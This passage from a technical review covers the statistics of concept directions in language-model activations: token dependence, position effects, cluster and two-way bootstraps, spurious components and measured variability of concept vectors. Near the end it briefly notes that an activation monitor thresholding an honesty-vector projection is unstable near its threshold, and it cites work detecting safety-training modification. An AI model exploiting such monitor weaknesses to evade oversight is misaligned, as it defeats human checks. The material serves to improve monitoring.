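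The ablation experiment is more direct. For each model, Cagnetta and Acevedo took the deepest layer with a public autoencoder and selected 500 long runs of the autoencoder's most persistent features. In each run, they removed the feature's direction from every activation except the last and measured how much the average autocorrelation with the last token fell. The table gives the reductions on The Pile, a large mixed collection of English text.

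| Model | One persistent feature | That feature and two others | All active features | One non-persistent feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.9% | 7.5% | 58.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.2% | 6.2% | 53.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.4% | 5.6% | 68.1% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8% | 20.3% | 65.8% | 0.2% |
| Pythia-160M | 12.2% | 18.0% | 43.7% | 0.7% |

A reduction of 3% is large for one direction among thousands. But in Gemma 2 9B, the persistent features accounted for about four times as much of an activation's squared length as the non-persistent feature (a median of 1.2% against 0.29%), so removing one would have had a larger effect regardless of persistence. The calculation also edits stored activations without rerunning the model, so it identifies directions that contribute to the similarity between tokens, but not what causes the model to maintain those directions.

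*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) measured how much of the extra activation along a feature's direction remained some number of tokens after the feature fired. In Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, this extra activation faded more slowly in real documents than in text spliced from sentences of different documents. Some of the persistence therefore comes from the document as a whole and not just from neighbouring words.

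The signal lasted much longer in some features than in others. Luo and colleagues then trained an autoencoder that learns a timescale for each feature. Most features were fast, but the slowest ones predicted the subject of the text nearly as well as features chosen using subject labels. A concept such as honesty or topic is more likely to be slow than a detail of grammar, so the average autocorrelation of a layer may understate how correlated a prompt's token activations are along that concept's direction.

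*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains high-level features to be similar across tokens of the same text, especially adjacent ones. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, object that features for concepts often fire at scattered positions instead of varying smoothly. But scattered firing does not make the tokens independent. If a feature fires at scattered positions in some texts and never in others, tokens from the same text still share a text-level effect, and dropping adjacent tokens will not remove it.

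### Positions can differ in distribution

Standard bootstrap theory also assumes that the rows all come from the same distribution, which can be false even when they are independent. Suppose a researcher takes one token from each of 1,000 unrelated prompts, half of them at position 3 and half at position 100. If the average activations at the two positions are 6 units apart along some direction, pooling them adds 3² = 9 to the variance along it. If the concept has variance 6, PCA will return the direction that separates the positions. That direction will be stable across bootstrap resamples, and adding more prompts will not fix the error.

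To measure the size of this effect, Song and Zhong computed the average activation at each position and compared the strongest direction among these averages with the strongest among all activations. For GPT-2 on web text, the ratio of their sizes was 0.84, averaged over layers. This is about 70% in terms of variance, so PCA on pooled GPT-2 tokens could easily return position as its first direction. For Llama 2, the ratio was only 0.14, or about 2% in terms of variance.

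Absolute position can affect activations in Llama 2 even though the model encodes only the distance between tokens. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) attributes this to the fact that a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so early tokens spread their attention over fewer candidates. The first token can attend only to itself, so if every prompt begins with the same start marker, the activation there is always identical, and later tokens attend to it. In the models studied, traces of absolute position were strongest in the first five tokens, about four times weaker in the next seven, and small beyond the first 25. These results come from attention scores, so they are only indirect evidence about the distribution of activations. *Short Data, Long Context* (2026) examined hidden states directly and found that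 the same input at different positions produced states that diverged more in later layers.

The spread of the activations also changes along a text. Lubana and colleagues estimated how many directions the activations use at each position, with a measure related to the effective rank but based on all the eigenvalues, not just the largest. The number rose steadily with position, but stayed nearly constant after they shuffled the positions. The autocorrelation at a given lag also varied with position, so a single autocorrelation curve per layer is a simplification.

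Subtracting one half of a contrast pair from the other cancels the average effect of position if both are read at the same position, but the covariance can still differ between positions. Cagnetta and Acevedo report that the first token's activation has a norm ten to a hundred times larger than a typical one, and that Qwen3-8B sometimes has a second such token in the same text. Researchers should leave these tokens out of a pooled data set, because PCA is very sensitive to rows with large norms.

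### Dependence that remains after extraction

The simplest way to avoid dependence between tokens is to take one position per prompt, as Lin and colleagues did with the last token of an opening segment. If that token has the same role in every prompt, such as ending the instruction, the activations also differ less in distribution.

Averaging over positions gives one row per prompt too. Der and colleagues average the activations over each turn of a conversation, which reduced 266 million tokens to about 1.58 million vectors. But averages over short turns are noisier than those over long ones, and turns from one conversation still share its topic. The population direction for averages may also differ from the one for last tokens, because models sometimes concentrate information at particular tokens.

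For the grid of 20 templates and 50 statements, the options are as follows.

| Rows | Number | Dependence that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Every position separately | 5,000 | Tokens, templates and statements |
| One position, or the average, per pair | 1,000 | Templates and statements |
| One position, one template only | 50 | None between statements, but every row shares the template |
| One position, each template once with a different statement | 20 | None |

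The last two rows assume that the researcher drew the statements independently, and the last row also assumes this for the templates. Independence is doubtful for the templates if one person wrote them all as paraphrases of each other, and for the statements if a language model wrote all 50 in a single response, because the earlier statements were in its context when it generated the later ones.

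With a single template, the template's effect aᵢ is the same in all 50 rows and adds nothing to the spread between them, so a bootstrap can't detect the dependence. Using each template once avoids this but discards 980 of the 1,000 pairs. The discarded pairs contain extra information, and how much depends on how large the template and statement effects are compared with the variation specific to each pair.

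## What does dependence do to the error bars, and can resampling whole prompts repair them?

Using each template only once makes the rows independent but throws away most of the data. The alternative is to keep every row and account for the dependence in the error bar. The ordinary bootstrap resamples individual rows, which can make the error bar several times too narrow. Resampling whole prompts largely corrects this if the prompts are independent and numerous and no single prompt dominates the data.

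Suppose 200 prompts supply 50 tokens each. A bootstrap resample of the 10,000 rows contains about 50 tokens from every prompt, give or take 7. Every resample therefore has nearly the same mix of prompts, so the peculiarities of these 200 prompts add little to the spread. A new study would use 200 different prompts, so its direction could differ from the original by much more than the resampled directions do.

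*The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) calculates the size of this effect for a mean, using over 100 million Netflix film ratings. On average, each rating is one of about 56,200 for the same film. Resampling individual ratings treats each one as if it were for a different film, so it understates the variance due to differences between films by a factor of about 56,200. Owen argues that nobody should trust a bootstrap for complicated statistics if it fails for a mean, and this concern applies to PCA.

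### A limit theorem for dependent rows

Anderson's formula for the tilt of a principal direction assumes independent rows. *Asymptotic Theory of Principal Component Analysis for Time Series Data* (Zhang and Tong, 2020) proves a counterpart for a single long series. The series must be stationary, meaning its statistical behaviour is the same at every time, and the number of coordinates must stay fixed as the series grows. If the eigenvalues are distinct, the errors in the directions are still approximately normal and shrink as 1/√n, but dependence changes the size of the chance covariances that cause the tilt.

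The result is simplest for Gaussian series in which the scores along different directions are unrelated at all times. Zhang and Tong write it in terms of frequencies. In terms of autocorrelations, the variance of the tilt from vₖ towards vᵢ is

λₖλᵢ / (n(λₖ − λᵢ)²) × [1 + 2(ρₖ(1)ρᵢ(1) + ρₖ(2)ρᵢ(2) + …)]

Here ρₖ(s) is the correlation between the scores along vₖ of two rows s steps apart, and ρᵢ(s) is the same for vᵢ. The part before the bracket is Anderson's formula.

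The two autocorrelations multiply, so dependence inflates the error only if scores along both directions are correlated from row to row. Suppose the concept's autocorrelation is 0.9 at the first lag and shrinks by the same factor at each further lag. The bracket is 9.5 if the competing direction follows the same pattern, and 2.6 if its autocorrelation is 0.5 at the first lag and halves at each further lag. If the competing scores are independent from row to row, the bracket is 1 and the naive formula is correct, however slowly the concept changes.

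Zhang and Tong tested the theorem on simulated Gaussian series with 5 coordinates and 5,000 time points. The general formula, which allows for correlations between directions at different times, gave standard errors for the directions' coordinates within about 6% of the true ones. Standard errors that assumed independent rows were off by as much as 20%. The simplified formula above also did poorly because it ignores those correlations, which were present in the simulated series, so we should use it to understand the mechanism, not to compute error bars.

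Zhang and Tong also conclude that dependence barely affects the share of variance that the leading components explain. Even under the assumption of independence, the standard errors for these shares were off by less than 0.2 percentage points. But this is an absolute difference, whereas they measured the errors for the directions as a ratio. With 5 coordinates and 5,000 rows, the standard error of such a share is only about half a percentage point. The largest discrepancy, 0.125 points, is probably a fifth or a quarter of that, which is similar to the discrepancy for the directions. The absolute differences are small mainly because 5,000 rows are enough to estimate the shares precisely.

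The figure for activations could exceed 20%, because the simulated series had only short-range dependence and a thousand times as many rows as coordinates. The theorem also requires the autocorrelation to decay to zero, but in deep layers it levels off above zero across a whole text.

### The design effect for tokens from the same prompt

For many short prompts, it is better to model any two tokens in the same prompt as equally correlated, regardless of position. We can then calculate how much the dependence affects the error bars.

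Let xₖ and xᵢ be a token's scores along the direction the researcher wants and along a competing one. They are Gaussian with mean zero and variances λₖ and λᵢ. Scores along the two directions are independent of each other, and so are scores from different prompts. Within a prompt, the scores of any two tokens have correlation rₖ along the first direction and rᵢ along the second.

The tilt comes from the chance covariance, which is the average of the products xₖxᵢ over all tokens. Each product has mean zero and variance λₖλᵢ. Two products from the same prompt have covariance rₖλₖ × rᵢλᵢ, because the two directions are independent and their covariances multiply. A prompt with m tokens contributes m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, so the variance of its summed products is

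mλₖλᵢ + m(m − 1)rₖrᵢλₖλᵢ = mλₖλᵢ × [1 + (m − 1)rₖrᵢ]

If tokens were independent, this variance would be mλₖλᵢ. Dependence therefore multiplies the variance of the tilt by a design effect of 1 + (m − 1)rₖrᵢ.

With 50 tokens per prompt, rₖ = 0.8 and rᵢ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.24, or about 12.8. The 10,000 tokens from 200 prompts then count as about 780 independent rows, and the true error is 3.6 times the naive one. The table varies the number of tokens and keeps the number of prompts at 200. These figures are calculated under the stated assumptions, and the two correlations are illustrative.

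| Tokens per prompt | Rows | Design effect | Equivalent independent rows | True error / naive error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 1 | 200 | 1 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 3.2 | 630 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 10,000 | 12.8 | 780 | 3.6 |
| 500 | 100,000 | 121 | 830 | 11 |

Extra tokens help at first, because tokens from the same prompt are not copies of each other. But the number of equivalent rows can never exceed 200/(0.8 × 0.3), or about 833. Beyond 50 tokens per prompt, accuracy barely improves, while the naive error bar keeps shrinking. Doubling the number of prompts would double the equivalent rows at any number of tokens per prompt.

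Econometricians call the same expression the Moulton factor. In *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide to regression with grouped data, MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) write it as 1 + (M − 1)ρ, where M is the group size and ρ is the correlation between two rows' contributions to the estimate. For a principal direction, a row's contribution is the product of its two scores, so ρ is rₖrᵢ. They warn that very small correlations can matter when groups are large. For example, if rₖrᵢ is 0.01, prompts of 500 tokens give a design effect of about 6.

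Each competing direction has its own design effect. With rₖ = 0.8 and 50 tokens per prompt, a direction that encodes a detail of grammar might have rᵢ = 0.02 and a design effect of 1.8, while one that encodes the topic might have rᵢ = 0.8 and a design effect of 32. The naive bootstrap would then understate the tilt towards the grammar direction by a quarter and the tilt towards the topic direction by a factor of almost six. It therefore gets the shape of the uncertainty wrong as well as its size, and it most understates confusion with other slowly changing features.

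rₖ is probably high for differences between the members of contrast pairs. After sign mixing, the variance along the concept direction includes the square of the average effect, which every token shares. In the example with an average difference of 3 and a scatter of variance 1, the shared part is 9 of the total variance of 10, so rₖ is at least 0.9 even if the scatter is independent from token to token. The design effect then depends almost entirely on rᵢ.

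### Resampling whole prompts

The cluster bootstrap avoids estimating these correlations. Its clusters are groups of related rows, not the clusters that k-means finds.

1. Put all rows from the same prompt into one group. A contrast pair counts as one prompt here.
2. Draw as many groups as the data contain, at random with replacement, and keep every row of each group drawn.
3. Run PCA on the combined rows, and record the direction.
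4. Repeat many times, and measure the spread.

Resampling whole prompts works because the covariance matrix is a sum with one term per prompt. Each term contains all the products between a prompt's scores, so it preserves any correlations among them. The terms are independent if the prompts are, so the method is then an ordinary bootstrap of independent terms. In the example with 200 prompts, it would recover the design effect of 12.8, apart from a small-sample loss of about 1/200.

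EPCA needs only a small change. Each bag should consist of whole prompts, and the correction factor √(n/N) should use the number of prompts instead of rows. With bags of 50 prompts drawn from 200, the factor is √(50/200), so the researcher would halve the raw spread.

The method requires independent groups, and MacKinnon and colleagues devote much of their guide to choosing them. If several prompts quote the same article, they belong in one group. If the groups are too small, rows in different groups are still dependent and the intervals are too narrow, increasingly so as each group gains rows. Making them too large leaves fewer groups, so the error is estimated less precisely. One common rule is to use the largest feasible groups. A more cautious rule is to try each level of grouping and use the one with the largest standard error.

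There must also be enough groups of roughly similar influence. MacKinnon and colleagues say that no number is safe in general. With the most common formula for standard errors, 20 groups can be enough in very favourable cases, but 200 can be too few in bad ones. In one simulation they cite, with 201 groups, half of the data belonged to a single group, and tests that should have rejected a true hypothesis 5% of the time rejected it nearly 50% of the time. They recommend leaving out one group at a time to see whether any one changes the estimate greatly. This is easy for a concept direction, by recomputing the angle without each prompt in turn.

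Most of this evidence comes from linear regression. MacKinnon and colleagues prefer a different bootstrap there, which reverses the signs of whole groups of residuals, but it can't be applied directly to PCA because PCA has no regression residuals. They recommend the cluster bootstrap for other models only with reservations, because little is known about its accuracy in small samples. For PCA, the argument from independent terms is sound when there are many prompts, but we can't use it to work out how many are enough.

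Unequal prompt lengths can change the estimated direction as well as its error, because a prompt with 500 tokens contributes ten times as many rows as one with 50. Skinner, Holmes and Smith (1986), in *The effect of sample design on principal component analysis*, study a similar problem in surveys that sample some parts of a population more heavily than others. They compare the usual PCA estimates with alternatives, including ones that weight each observation by the inverse of its probability of selection, and derive approximations for the bias. Resampling whole prompts would not reveal such a bias, because long prompts still contribute more rows in every resample. If the researcher is interested in a population where every prompt counts equally, averaging the covariance contributions within each prompt first would give the prompts equal weight.

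### Blocks of consecutive tokens

A single long text has no separate prompts to resample, but the moving block bootstrap can be used instead. It draws blocks of consecutive rows and joins them until the resample is as long as the original. This preserves the dependence within each block but breaks it where blocks join, so the series has to be stationary, and rows further apart than the length of a block have to be nearly independent.

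Zhang and Tong tested this method on series of 2,000 time points with 5 coordinates, using blocks of 10. They compared its standard errors with those computed from the Gaussian version of their theorem. The table gives the average error in the standard errors of the first direction's coordinates.

| Noise in the simulated series | Gaussian formula | Block bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, autoregressive series | 1.7% | 1.8% |
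| Gaussian with 1% outliers | 1.9% | 9.1% |
| Moderately heavy tails (t with 8 degrees of freedom) | 11.7% | 2.1% |
| Heavy tails (t with 5 degrees of freedom) | 29.0% | 3.2% |

The block bootstrap is clearly better when the tails are heavy, because it does not rely on the Gaussian formula for the variance of the products. It does less well with outliers because PCA itself is sensitive to unusual rows.

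Zhang and Tong also applied the block bootstrap to the daily returns of ten shares over 106 days, to test which shares contributed significantly to each of the first four directions. The formula for independent Gaussian rows marked 26 of the 40 coordinates as significant, and the block bootstrap marked 17. This changed how they interpreted the directions. The second contrasted finance with both technology and health under the Gaussian formula, but only with technology under the block bootstrap. Some of this difference is due to heavy tails rather than dependence, since the Gaussian formula ignores both.

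For activations from many prompts, resampling blocks of tokens is a poor substitute for resampling whole prompts. In the equal-correlation example, a block of 10 tokens captures a design effect of only 1 + 9 × 0.24 = 3.2 out of 12.8, so the error bar would be half as wide as it should be. Longer blocks capture more, but the block must be as long as the text if the correlation does not decay within it. The block bootstrap is more suitable when the researcher is studying one particular long document and the slowly decaying part of the dependence is weak.

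### Templates crossed with statements

The cluster bootstrap also fails for the grid of 20 templates and 50 statements, because no way of grouping the pairs makes the groups independent.

Owen recommends drawing the templates and the statements separately, each with replacement, and taking every pair of a drawn template and a drawn statement. He calls this the pigeonhole bootstrap. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) explains the counting, which works the same way for templates and statements, using an experiment in which participants respond to words. If a resample includes a participant twice and a word three times, every row with that participant and that word appears six times.

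We can compare the methods with a calculation for a mean. This is close to the PCA problem when the concept's average effect is much larger than everything else. PCA on sign-mixed differences then nearly returns the mean difference, and its tilt towards any other direction is the average score along that direction divided by the size of the effect. Suppose the researcher keeps one row per pair, which gives 1,000 rows, and the scores along the competing direction have variance 1. Differences between templates account for 0.1 of that variance, differences between statements for another 0.1, and variation specific to each pair for the remaining 0.8. The true variance of the mean is

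0.1/20 + 0.1/50 + 0.8/1,000 = 0.0078

The table shows what each bootstrap would estimate on average.

| What the researcher resamples | Estimated variance | Estimated / true standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Single pairs | 0.0010 | 0.36 |
| Whole statements | 0.0027 | 0.59 |
| Whole templates | 0.0055 | 0.84 |
| Templates and statements separately | 0.0090 | 1.07 |

Templates and statements explain only a fifth of the variance here, but resampling single pairs still makes the error bar almost three times too narrow. Two-way resampling makes it about 7% too wide, because resampling both templates and statements counts pair-specific variation about three times. If nearly all the variation were pair-specific, the error bar would be considerably too wide.

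Owen cites Peter McCullagh's proof that no bootstrap can be exact for crossed data, even for the mean of a complete grid. He mentions that subtracting twice the naive variance would roughly remove the excess, but the result can be negative, and suggests that a slightly wide interval may be preferable. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (Owen and Eckles, 2011) extends the approach to three or more crossed factors, such as templates, statements and personas.

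These variance formulas are for means, but *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves that two-way resampling is asymptotically valid for the distribution of the data as a whole. This extends to statistics that depend smoothly on that distribution, including a principal direction whose eigenvalue is well separated. The result holds as the numbers of templates and statements both grow, provided that each set is a random sample from the population the researcher wants to generalise to. Random sampling is easier to arrange for statements than for templates.

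### The limit with five templates

Good templates are laborious to write, so studies may have only a handful. Five templates give only 126 distinct resamples, because a resample depends only on how many times each template appears. Drawing 10,000 resamples would only repeat those 126. Resampling statements too gives many more combinations, but the template part of the variation still comes from the same 126. *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* (2009) gives the general count for n observations, which is the number of ways to choose n items from 2n − 1, and warns that bootstrap intervals become less reliable with six or fewer observations.

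The more basic problem is that five templates are too few to show much about how templates vary in general. For example, if we average five independent normal values, an interval of 1.96 bootstrap standard errors on either side should contain the true mean 95% of the time, but does so only about 85% of the time. MacKinnon and colleagues describe the common practice of replacing 1.96 with a value from the t distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of groups. For five groups that value is 2.78, which raises the coverage to about 93%. This correction applies to a single number, and there is no equally simple one for a direction's confidence cone.

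More elaborate intervals do not fully solve the problem either. Owen (2025), in *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean*, compared methods on samples of 2 to 20 independent values. The bootstrap t, which divides each resample's error by its own standard error, had good coverage, but its intervals were long and varied greatly in length. The bias-corrected accelerated bootstrap gave shorter intervals, but their coverage was often far too low. Replacing the whole-number counts of how often each value is drawn with continuous random weights gave a better compromise. Using one such weight per template would remove the limit of 126 combinations, but the data would still contain only five templates.

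Adding statements does not make up for having too few templates. With the variances from the grid example, 5 templates and 200 statements also give 1,000 pairs, but the variance of the mean is 0.1/5 + 0.1/200 + 0.8/1,000 = 0.0213. That is 2.7 times the value for 20 templates and 50 statements, and nearly all of it comes from the templates. A researcher limited to 1,000 pairs should therefore put more effort into templates.

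### Spurious components

Even with the right groups, resampling cannot remove the high-dimensional errors that affect independent rows, and its accuracy is now limited more by the number of prompts than by the number of tokens. Dependence can also create a component where none exists. In *Spurious Factor Analysis*, Onatski and Wang (2021) study large sets of unrelated non-stationary series, such as random walks, where each value is the previous one plus a random step. They show that a few principal components explain nearly all the variation in these series, so the usual plot of the eigenvalues looks as if there were a small number of real factors.

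This happens because a random walk drifts slowly. Over a limited stretch, most walks drift mainly up or mainly down, so independent walks appear strongly correlated, either positively or negatively. PCA combines them into a few smooth trends.

Hamilton, Ma and Xi (2026), in *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables*, simulated 100 unrelated series, half of them random walks and half pure noise. The first three components appeared to explain 38% of the variance with 100 time points, and still 37% with 1,000. They also found spurious components in stationary series that change very slowly compared with the length of the recording.

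For activations, the time points are token positions and the series are the coordinates of the activation. Activations tend to stay similar from one token to the next, and their distribution changes along a text, though they are not random walks. PCA on the tokens of one long text could therefore return a direction that reflects only how the activations happened to drift in that text. Resampling single tokens would give such a direction a narrow error bar, because every resample contains the same drift. Resampling blocks of tokens would do much the same if the drift lasts longer than a block.

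Resampling whole texts is a much better safeguard when there are many texts. If each text drifts in its own direction, the drifts partly cancel in the pooled covariance matrix, and any trend that depends on a few texts changes from resample to resample. But a drift that all the texts share, such as an effect of position, appears in every resample.

Onatski and Wang advise researchers to repeat the analysis on the changes from one time point to the next and compare the results. Hamilton and colleagues instead remove the part of each series that can be predicted from its own past. When they predicted only one step ahead, a standard criterion correctly gave zero common factors in every simulated data set, even with 100 time points. Both remedies are less suitable for concept directions because, like subtracting each text's mean, they would remove much of any concept that stays nearly constant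 through an answer.

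## What has been measured about the sampling variability of concept directions?

Formulas and simulations predict how much a concept direction should vary between sets of prompts, but researchers have to refit the direction on real activations to measure the variation. Most studies that do this use classifiers or differences of means instead of PCA.

The most thorough study of this variability is *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026). Been Kim and colleagues introduced these vectors in 2018 to explain image classifiers. A researcher collects examples of a concept, such as striped textures, along with random reference examples, and trains a linear classifier to distinguish the network's activations on the two sets. The classifier's weight vector is the concept activation vector, so a different random reference set gives a different vector.

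### Fifty refits at each sample size

For each reference-set size N between 10 and 300, Wenkmann and Garreau drew 50 reference sets and fitted a vector to each. They measured variability by summing the variances of the vector's coordinates across the 50 fits, and repeated the experiment ten times. They drew the reference sets from pools of 1,000 to 50,000 examples, so the spread measures sampling variability directly rather than estimating it by bootstrap.

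The experiments covered image classifiers, a small network that predicts income from tabular data, two language models (a BERT sentiment classifier and SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct) and two models that combine images and text (CLIP and LLaVA-1.5). Wenkmann and Garreau conclude that variability falls approximately as 1/N in all of them. They fit curves of the form a/N + b to many of the results. The table gives values from these fitted curves for one layer of the image classifier ResNet-50 and one layer of BERT. Exact 1/N decay would reduce the variance 30-fold between N = 10 and N = 300.

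| Estimator | ResNet-50, N = 10 | ResNet-50, N = 300 | Reduction | BERT, N = 10 | BERT, N = 300 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.73 | 0.035 | 21-fold | 0.24 | 0.008 | 30-fold |
| Logistic regression | 0.87 | 0.126 | 7-fold | 0.52 | 0.134 | 4-fold |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.79 | 0.498 | 1.6-fold | 0.48 | 0.224 | 2-fold |

The 1/N rule describes the difference of means well. For the two classifiers, the constant b accounts for most of the remaining variance at N = 300. The theory predicts that the variance decays to zero, so b may partly reflect a slow approach to the 1/N rate. Even so, a researcher who trains a classifier on a few hundred examples can't count on halving the variance by doubling N.

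These variances can be converted to angles if the vectors have length one, which is consistent with the ResNet-50 values all staying below 1. The average cosine between two independent refits is then one minus the variance. At N = 300, this gives an average cosine of 0.97 (15°) for the difference of means, 0.87 (29°) for logistic regression and 0.50 (60°) for the support vector machine.

The difference of means also takes little computation, because it needs only two averages and no optimisation. Wenkmann and Garreau cite earlier work that found it about 46 times faster than logistic regression, and on the tabular data it gave the lowest variability for any given computing time. They recommend it, with as many reference examples as possible, when the direction itself has to be stable. PCA has a further source of instability, because its error also depends on the eigenvalue gap.

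### What the 1/N theorem assumes

The main theorem covers logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, where the number of concept examples n is fixed and the number of random references N grows. If β_N is the fitted weight vector and β_∞ is its limit, then √N(β_N − β_∞) approaches a normal distribution with mean zero. Under a further technical condition, this implies that the variance of β_N shrinks as 1/N. The proof needs four assumptions and adapts earlier work by Owen, who also devised the pigeonhole bootstrap.

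- **The random examples surround the concept mean.** In every direction from the average concept activation, at least some fixed share of the reference population lies more than some fixed distance away.
- **The intercept falls at the right rate.** As references outnumber concept examples, the classifier has to lower its baseline probability of "concept" roughly in proportion to 1/N.
- **The weight vector converges.** There is a fixed vector β_∞ that β_N approaches.
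- **The activations have light tails.** Very long activations must be rare enough for certain exponential averages to be finite, which is true of Gaussian or bounded activations.

The theorem relies heavily on the convergence assumption, because it gives the rate at which the direction converges without proving that it does. Wenkmann and Garreau checked the assumptions empirically, but the theorem also keeps the number of coordinates fixed while N grows, and 300 references are few for a layer with thousands of coordinates. The tail assumption is easy to satisfy formally because activations are bounded in practice, but a few extremely long activation vectors could still slow convergence.

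None of this is necessary for the difference of means. If the references are independent with covariance matrix Σ_z, the variance of the vector is exactly the sum of the diagonal entries of Σ_z, divided by N, for any N.

### The concept examples were held fixed

In the main experiments, all 50 refits used the same concept examples. Wenkmann and Garreau chose this design because labelled examples are scarce and random ones are plentiful. A typical concept in Broden, the image collection they used, has about 50 examples. The measured variance therefore excludes variation from changing the concept examples, which would usually differ in a new study too.

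We can estimate the size of the omission for the difference of means. If the concept examples are also independent draws, with covariance matrix Σ_x, the full variance is

tr(Σ_x)/n + tr(Σ_z)/N

where tr stands for the sum of the diagonal entries. Suppose the two sums are equal, n is 50 and N is 300. The concept examples then contribute 1/50 and the references 1/300, so the experiment would capture only a seventh of the variance, and an error bar based on it would be 2.6 times too narrow. Concept examples are probably less varied than random ones, which would make the omission smaller. However, adding references can't reduce it, just as adding statements can't make up for having too few templates.

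In an appendix, Wenkmann and Garreau held the reference procedure fixed and varied the number of concept examples. More examples generally made the vector more stable for images, tables, text and CLIP. They drew these examples from a single pool for each concept, so the results don't show how much the vector would change if someone else had assembled the pool. They also warn that a larger concept set can still represent the concept poorly.

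Contrast pairs avoid part of this problem, because resampling whole pairs varies the positive and negative prompts together.

### Why a score can stay noisy after the direction settles

Researchers often use a concept activation vector to compute a TCAV score. For each zebra image, for example, they calculate a sensitivity, which is how much the network's "zebra" output would rise if the activation moved slightly towards "striped". The TCAV score is the share of zebra images with a positive sensitivity, however small or large that sensitivity is.

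The variance of each sensitivity falls as 1/N, like that of the vector, but the sign may still change between refits. If sampling noise gives the sensitivities a standard deviation of 0.1 at N = 10, the standard deviation is about 0.018 at N = 300. The table shows how often a refit would make the sensitivity negative under this assumption.

| Sensitivity with unlimited references | Negative at N = 10 | Negative at N = 300 |
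|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2% | practically never |
| 0.02 | 42% | 14% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |

The sign of an image's sensitivity will eventually settle if the sensitivity is 0.02, but it will keep changing between runs if the sensitivity is exactly zero. Adding more zebra images does not average out these changes, because every image in a run uses the same vector and many borderline images may change sign together. If a fifth of the images are at zero and all change sign together, the score jumps by 0.2 between runs, which gives a standard deviation of 0.1.

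Wenkmann and Garreau report that the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant in most settings, but their fitted curves are less uniform. In one BERT layer, the score's standard deviation fell only from 0.24 to 0.15 between N = 10 and N = 300 with logistic regression, but from 0.21 to 0.04 with the difference of means. In the later of the two ResNet-50 layers, the score's variance fell about tenfold with logistic regression, slightly more than the variance of the concept vector. Borderline inputs are a convincing explanation where the score stays noisy, but how often this happens depends on the layer and the estimator.

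To stabilise the score, they recommend splitting the references into several sets, computing a score from each and averaging the scores. The variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of sets. Every run uses the same concept examples, though, so averaging does not reduce the error that comes from those examples. A monitor that turns the projection onto an honesty vector into a yes-or-no answer would be similarly unstable for inputs near its threshold.

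Two other papers bootstrap such scores. *Best of both worlds* (2021) refits concept activation vectors on resamples of the labelled data and computes 95% percentile intervals for the difference between two models' TCAV scores. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) resamples 16 contrast pairs 1,000 times to get an interval for a score that measures how well a direction separates positive from negative prompts. Across 14 models and three concepts, the median interval was 3.36 units wide, and 62% of the intervals contained the pass threshold of 3.5.

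One of those intervals did not contain its own estimate. For harmful content in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the score was 8.37 and the interval ran from 3.64 to 7.95. According to the paper, the score is too high because it uses whichever direction best separates the available pairs. Percentile intervals do not correct this bias, so these intervals are better evidence that 16 pairs are too few than of where the true score lies.

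### Contrast pairs in a language model

The most useful measurements for the kind of data that most concept directions come from are in Braun's (2026) thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Braun computed difference-of-means vectors for Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 data sets about a model's behaviour and personality. For most data sets, the vector from 100 contrast pairs had a cosine above 0.9 with the vector from 500 pairs. With 150 pairs, the cosine reached 0.95.

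The smaller sets were subsets of the same 500 pairs, so they share some of the reference vector's errors. To see how much this matters, let q be the total variance of a single pair's difference divided by the squared length of the average difference. If the pairs are independent, the vector from n pairs has a cosine of about 1/√(1 + q/n) with the population direction. Its cosine with the 500-pair vector that contains it is about

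√((1 + q/500) / (1 + q/n))

Setting this to 0.9 for n = 100 gives q ≈ 31. The cosine between the 100-pair vector and the population direction is then 0.87, or an angle of 29°, so the overlap overstates the vector's accuracy only slightly. But two researchers who each collected their own 100 pairs would get vectors with a cosine of only about 0.76, or an angle of 40°. For most of the data sets 0.9 is a lower limit, so agreement would be closer for many of them. If the pairs share templates or topics, the agreement between separate studies would be worse.

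### PCA on the activations of a weather model

At least one study has bootstrapped PCA on a neural network's activations, though the network was a small version of Aurora, a weather forecasting model (Kasteleyn and Lucic, 2026, *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?*). For each day, they took the activations over the United States at the network's most compressed layer and summarised each feature by its mean, standard deviation and root mean square over the region. They then ran PCA on these summaries and used 1,000 bootstrap resamples to measure how stable the directions were.

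The seasonal data covered 2005, with about 91 days per season. The first direction separated winter from summer and accounted for 24.1% of the variance. Its average cosine across resamples was 0.998, which corresponds to an angle of about 4°. The third direction was also stable, with an average cosine of 0.977. In a second data set, with only 17 storm days and 30 calm days, the third direction's average cosine was 0.650, with a standard deviation of 0.269.

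Kasteleyn and Lucic attribute this instability to the small sample and to differences between individual storms. Nearly equal eigenvalues could also cause it, especially if Kasteleyn and Lucic didn't match directions across resamples, a step they don't describe.

The 0.998 figure probably overstates the direction's accuracy, because consecutive days have similar weather and resampling single days ignores this. All the seasonal data also came from one year, so resampling can't show how the direction would differ in another year. The direction may well be accurate anyway, since winter and summer differ so much, but this bootstrap is weak evidence of that.

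A stable direction can still represent the wrong concept. *Molecules Meet Language* (2026) trains linear probes for chemical properties in a model of molecules and refits them on 100 bootstrap resamples. The median cosine with the original direction was close to 1 for nearly all properties. It stayed high when the probes predicted residual versions of the properties, meant to remove the influence of confounding variables. Stability is therefore no reason to prefer either version, and the paper warns against treating it as evidence that a direction is free of confounding.

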